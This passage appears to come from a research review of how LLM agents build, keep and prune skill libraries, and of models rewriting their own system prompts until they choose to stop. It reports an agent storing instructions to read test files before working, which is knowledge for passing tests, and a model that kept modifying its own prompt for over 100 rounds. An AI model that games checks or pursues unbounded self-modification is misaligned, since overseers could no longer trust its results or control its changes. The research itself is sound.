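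The new rule's decisions were also more consistent from one task to another, but still not very consistent. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the rule based on gain. Decisions also differed between models, so it isn't safe to delete a skill from a shared collection just because one model no longer needs it.

Which rule is better depends on what the library is for. If one agent faces a steady stream of similar tasks, it is reasonable to delete an uncovered skill as clutter. A public collection serves many models and tasks, so there is more reason to keep the skill. The proposed rule can also delete skills that still help, such as one that raises success from 80% to 100%. However, Wang and colleagues detected no loss from deleting the skills the rule selected on SkillsBench.

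Neither rule measures how long the agent takes. In the new-world test, Voyager succeeded almost as often without its library, so a rule based only on success might have retired most of the skills, even though the library cut the number of iterations by about a third.

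## When agents choose what to keep, do they stop collecting?

In most of the systems described so far, the scaffold determines how long a library keeps growing. In four experiments from 2026, the model at least partly controls this, and it often stops collecting. One agent with a folder for notes did most of its writing in the first third of its tasks, and it wrote only three times in 192 tasks on software that was already familiar to it.

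However, the agent was prompted to write down only what was new, so it may have been following instructions. The wording of the prompt matters in all four experiments, and in none of them is the agent told that there will be no later tasks.

### A folder for notes

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three kinds of business software: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for accounts, stock and staff records. The agents typed commands in a terminal, mostly to send requests to the software's API, the interface through which programs read and change its records. Typical tasks were ordering a laptop with certain options and creating an invoice.

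In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went through each platform's tasks once, in a fixed order. After each task, the scaffold reset everything except a folder called "skills", where the agent could keep notes.

The scaffold saved nothing automatically, but the prompt contained detailed instructions. The agent was to search the folder before every task, record working procedures and failed approaches, and correct old files instead of adding new ones on the same topic. After each task, it was to write or update a skill if it had "learned something genuinely new". The prompt also ruled out duplicates: "Do not write a skill if it would duplicate what is already documented."

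| Platform (tasks) | Success, without → with folder | Cost per task | Tool calls per task | Files at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (330) | 73.6% → 77.0% | $0.78 → $0.44 | 10.5 → 8.7 | 11 |
| GitLab (192) | 76.5% → 78.1% | $0.28 → $0.31 | 8.8 → 9.9 | 2 |
| ERPNext (207) | 67.6% → 72.9% | $0.46 → $0.35 | 13.0 → 11.7 | 25 |
| All (729) | 72.7% → 76.1% | $0.56 → $0.38 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 38 |

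The cost saving is better established than the gain in success rate. The overall gain of 3.4 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, if we treat the two runs as independent. On ServiceNow, the cost fell by 34 cents per task, while repeated runs with other models varied by at most about 6 cents.

On ServiceNow and ERPNext, the folder grew quickly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off. The agent may have stopped adding to it once it had what it needed, but there were also fewer new types of task left to encounter. ServiceNow's 330 tasks cover 33 types, with ten variants of each. If the tasks were in random order, the agent would have met about 98% of the types within the first third, so even an agent that wrote down every new procedure would have produced a similar curve.

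ERPNext is a slightly better test. It has 82 task types, mostly with two or three variants each, so the agent would have seen only about 63% of the types by the same point. But many of these types involve the same kind of record, such as a sales invoice, and the agent kept one file per kind of record.

On GitLab, the agent ended with two files, one about an undocumented template name and one about the codes for access levels. Bechard and colleagues suggest that the model already knew GitLab's API well. This result fits the earlier rule for saving skills, because a note that saves almost no steps isn't worth writing. The agent also made 1.1 more tool calls per task with the folder than without it, about what we would expect if it searched a nearly empty folder every time.

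An agent with a strong final goal of collecting would presumably have written down more. But although this agent judged what counted as new, the prompt limited it to new information, so we can't tell how far it held back because more notes would be useless and how far because of the instruction. Separating the two would take another run with a prompt that mentions the folder but gives no advice about when to use it.

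### What the notes contained

All 38 files were labeled "verified", which the agent was supposed to do only after a procedure had worked on a later task. If the labels are right, the use rate was 100%, compared with 16 to 21% for Opus's robot-control libraries in SEAR. However, the agent assigned the labels itself, and each file covers a whole topic, so it has more chances to be useful than a single function does.

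The procedure in a file is often just one request. Most of the text lists field names, valid values and mistakes to avoid. In one ServiceNow task, the agent had to create a change request with a specific "impact". Without notes, it made two failed searches before discovering that the software keeps the impact codes in a different table. The task took 5 tool calls and cost $0.34 with notes, compared with 8 calls and $0.51 without them.

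Some of the notes were useful only because of the scaffold. On all three platforms, the notes include warnings about quotation marks in terminal commands, which often broke the agent's requests. Bechard and colleagues also tested the same model with no terminal, folder or notes, just a single function for sending requests. This agent succeeded on 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each. The simpler tool saved 41 cents per task, compared with 18 cents for the notes. An agent can therefore accumulate useful knowledge about a problem that its designers could have removed.

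### Eleven models and their libraries

Other models keep more. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the tip-pruning system of the same name, tested eleven models on 166 office tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family follow the same workflow, such as extracting records from scanned documents, and get progressively harder. The agent starts each family with an empty library.

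After every task, the scaffold shows the model a record of its attempt and the test results. The model must then return a patch, which lists files to add, change or delete. The stated purpose is to help "a future agent" with similar tasks. The prompt instructs the model to update an existing skill rather than create "a parallel duplicate", and to return an empty patch if the attempt doesn't justify a useful change.

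| Model | Skills per family | Tasks that used a skill | Success without library | Success with library | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 46% | 62.7% | 71.1% | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 | 81% | 33.1% | 36.7% | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.10 | 85% | 52.4% | 46.4% | −6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.50 | 61% | 58.4% | 60.8% | +2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.50 | 67% | 55.4% | 56.0% | +0.6 |
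| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.50 | 33% | 28.3% | 34.9% | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 | 73% | 49.4% | 55.4% | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.55 | 53% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.60 | 51% | 37.3% | 36.7% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 5.20 | 67% | 24.7% | 24.1% | −0.6 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12% | 45.2% | 44.6% | −0.6 |

The third column gives the share of tasks in which the agent opened at least one stored skill, which is different from the use rate. The library is empty during the first task of each family, so this share cannot exceed 88%.

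The eight models with fewer than three skills per family gained 2.7 points on average, while each of the three with more than four completed one task fewer. This pattern is only suggestive because the success rates seem to come from a single pass over the tasks. Even the gain for Opus 4.6 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are independent. GPT-5.3 Codex completed ten fewer tasks with a library than without one, even though it had only about one skill per family and used its library at nearly every opportunity.

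Qwen-Coder-Next is the clearest case here of an agent collecting more than it uses. It produced 109 skills across the 20 families, but opened a stored skill in only 20 tasks. According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen models and some of the MiniMax runs tended to turn almost every task into a new skill.

The prompt doesn't fully explain this, because it told the models to avoid duplicates. But the behavior doesn't show that the models value having skills, either. The benchmark doesn't penalize adding a file, and the scaffold asks for a patch after every task, so adding a file is an easy way to comply. To merge two skills, a model has to work out what they have in common, which a weaker model may be unable to do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models differ more in their ability to repair bad skills than in their ability to write skills.

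### Growth inside a single skill

Opus 4.6 ended with only 21 skills for 20 families, but a skill can hold several files, and Opus kept adding to the skills it had. After a task about hospital beds, for example, it expanded its skill for Excel formulas with a new script, a reference document and a longer list of faults.

The software that Opus used to edit spreadsheets writes formulas without calculating their results, so a test that checks the results finds empty cells. The skill explains how to fill in those cells, but its first instruction is to find and read the test file before writing any formulas. So some of what Opus accumulated was knowledge about passing tests, which may be less useful in ordinary work.

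Choosing what to keep still seems to have helped. Opus succeeded roughly 50% of the time when it had the full history of its earlier attempts instead of a library, compared with 63% when it had no memory. This control used only one model, but it suggests that the library's benefit didn't come simply from having more past experience in the context.

### Skills for the task at hand

An agent may also save a skill because it will need that skill again within minutes. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents 126 tasks that repeat the same steps for three to five items, such as looking up facts about several breeds of cat. The agent can make each request separately, or it can write a script that combines the requests, save it as a skill and run it for each item. One prompt reads: "Use save_skill to create reusable workflows and execute_skill to run them."

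With these commands available, GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer tokens, and its success rate rose from 87% to 90%. Across eight models, saved skills ran an average of 3.2 to 4.8 times each. Most of these runs probably took place within the task that produced the skill, although Chen and colleagues call them reuse. The average task has 3.7 items, so running a skill once per item would give about the same figure. Skills also ran more often on tasks with more items, averaging between 2.3 and 3.0 runs on the easiest tasks and between 3.0 and 4.9 on the hardest.

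In a test of transfer between tasks, agents received skills from easier versions of a task and could not write new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost on the hard tasks fell by 24%, compared with 72% when it could write skills during those tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 39% and 70%.

Another comparison shows that little of the saving depends on keeping anything. On 48 of the tasks, the researchers had agents write single-use scripts and then discarded the scripts.

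| Model | Method | Tokens per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Separate requests | 1.72 million | 98% |
| | Saved skills | 0.34 million | 90% |
| | Discarded scripts | 0.16 million | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | Separate requests | 1.18 million | 94% |
| | Saved skills | 0.26 million | 90% |
| | Discarded scripts | 0.06 million | 85% |

Success rates with saved skills and discarded scripts differ by two or three tasks, in opposite directions for the two models. Discarding scripts uses far fewer tokens with both models. Most of the token reduction apparently comes from replacing a long series of requests with code, which is consistent with Suppa and Kopčan's earlier finding that agents gained little from keeping their tools. A single-use script is also simpler to write because it doesn't have to work for other inputs.

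Building new skills out of old ones didn't reliably help either. When Chen and colleagues allowed skills to call other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded 96% of the time, but used over 50% more tokens. In one failure, a basic skill returned incomplete data about a rare dog breed, which crashed the skill that called it, and then the skill that called that one. An agent that keeps its library simple may therefore be choosing sensibly.

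SkillCraft reports less about when agents decide to save skills. Its main measures cover how often saved skills run and whether they work, but not how often an agent passes up a chance to save one. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made nine separate requests to look up three cat breeds and never saved a skill, despite the prompt. Chen and colleagues say stronger models use skills only when the skills help, while weaker ones follow the prompt more rigidly.

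The example shows that a model can decline an invitation to save. Declining may not have been a good decision, since having the skill commands cut this model's average cost on the easiest tasks by 69%. We also can't tell from one example how often the model declined.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

A more direct way to study stopping is to let a model keep changing itself until it says it has finished. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, did this with system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Rewriting a system prompt, like adding to a skill library, is an attempt at self-improvement that leaves the weights unchanged. But a system prompt isn't a skill library, because it usually contains general guidance and the model reads all of it every time.

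Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted a draft or declared that it had finished. If it adopted one, the scaffold started another round. The run therefore continued until the model decided to stop, whereas the terminal agent had to decide to save.

Stroganov ran six models three times under each of three instructions:

- **Freedom:** "There is no assigned goal." The model could declare itself finished immediately.
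- **Happiness:** "Your task is to create a version of yourself that is happier."
- **Improvement:** "Your task is to create a better version of yourself."

The default limit was 20 rounds. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared itself finished.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 9/9 | 72% |
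| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 9/9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 6/9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/9 | 4% |

The Claude models adopted about three prompts per run on average before stopping. GPT-4o stopped by itself in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs by hand to 101 rounds, and the model still didn't stop. Most of the other unfinished runs reached the 20-round limit, so those models might have stopped later. Grok-4's improvement runs ended slightly before the limit because they ran out of context.

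The instruction strongly affected whether the four non-Claude models stopped. They declared themselves finished in 9 of 12 runs with no assigned goal, 3 of 12 when told to become happier, and 1 of 12 when told to become better. Much of their persistence therefore seems to come from being given a goal. Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction, which is true of the Claude models.

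Even with no assigned goal, the models wrote at least one new prompt in every run. But they had tools for rewriting prompts and little else to do, so this is weak evidence that they would try to improve spontaneously. A fairer test would include those tools among many others during ordinary work.

### Were the changes improvements?

A model can keep changing its prompt without accumulating anything. GPT-4o's prompts in the long run stayed at about 200 to 300 words, although around 30% of the words were new each time. It once replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" in its section titles and called the result a remarkable evolution. GPT-5.1's prompts, by contrast, grew from roughly 800 to 2,400 words in improvement mode.

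To check whether the changes helped, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers with the prompts from before and after a change. The same model, using the older prompt, judged which answer was better without knowing which was which. It compared each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted only preferences that stayed the same. Gemini was no longer available for this audit.

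| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The Claude models' changes did best, but most of their wins came from the first prompt they wrote. Their six later changes were about evenly split between better, worse and indistinguishable, so the models seem to have stopped around the point where further changes no longer helped. Across all five models, the first prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

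GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers all 20 times. The answers may have been equally good, but a judge that always picks the first answer would produce the same result even if one were clearly better. Using a different model as the judge would help distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.1 did show consistent preferences, usually for the answers from its older, shorter prompts.

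How the models tested their drafts also helps to explain their behaviour. The Claude models held 14 to 18 test conversations per round and rejected about 70% of their drafts, while GPT-4o held fewer than three and adopted 96%. An agent that wanted greater capability for its own sake would have good reason to check that each change was an improvement, so GPT-4o's persistence looks more like carrying out the next step of a loop. The Claude models behaved more as if they were weighing the benefits of another change, although they could also have learnt in training to finish jobs promptly.

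### Taking away later use

These four experiments cannot separate saving for later use from collecting as a final goal, because no agent was told that what it saved would never be useful again. Stroganov's freedom mode comes closest to removing the prompted goal, but the model could still reasonably expect its new prompt to matter.

SkillFlow's scaffold discards the library at the end of each family, so the final patch has no later use. The model doesn't know this, and the scaffold still tells it that the patch is for a future agent. When SkillCraft discards scripts, it does so more openly, but it also removes the save command, so the agent can't choose whether to keep them.

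A small change would bring SkillFlow close to the test with no later tasks. Before the last patch in each family, the researchers could tell the model that they are about to delete the library and will deduct points for every file it adds or expands. Each model would face this decision 20 times, once per family. If a model never saved anything, and the trials were independent, we could be 95% confident that it would save something in less than 14% of such trials. If it kept saving, the next step would be to check whether it was acting out of habit.
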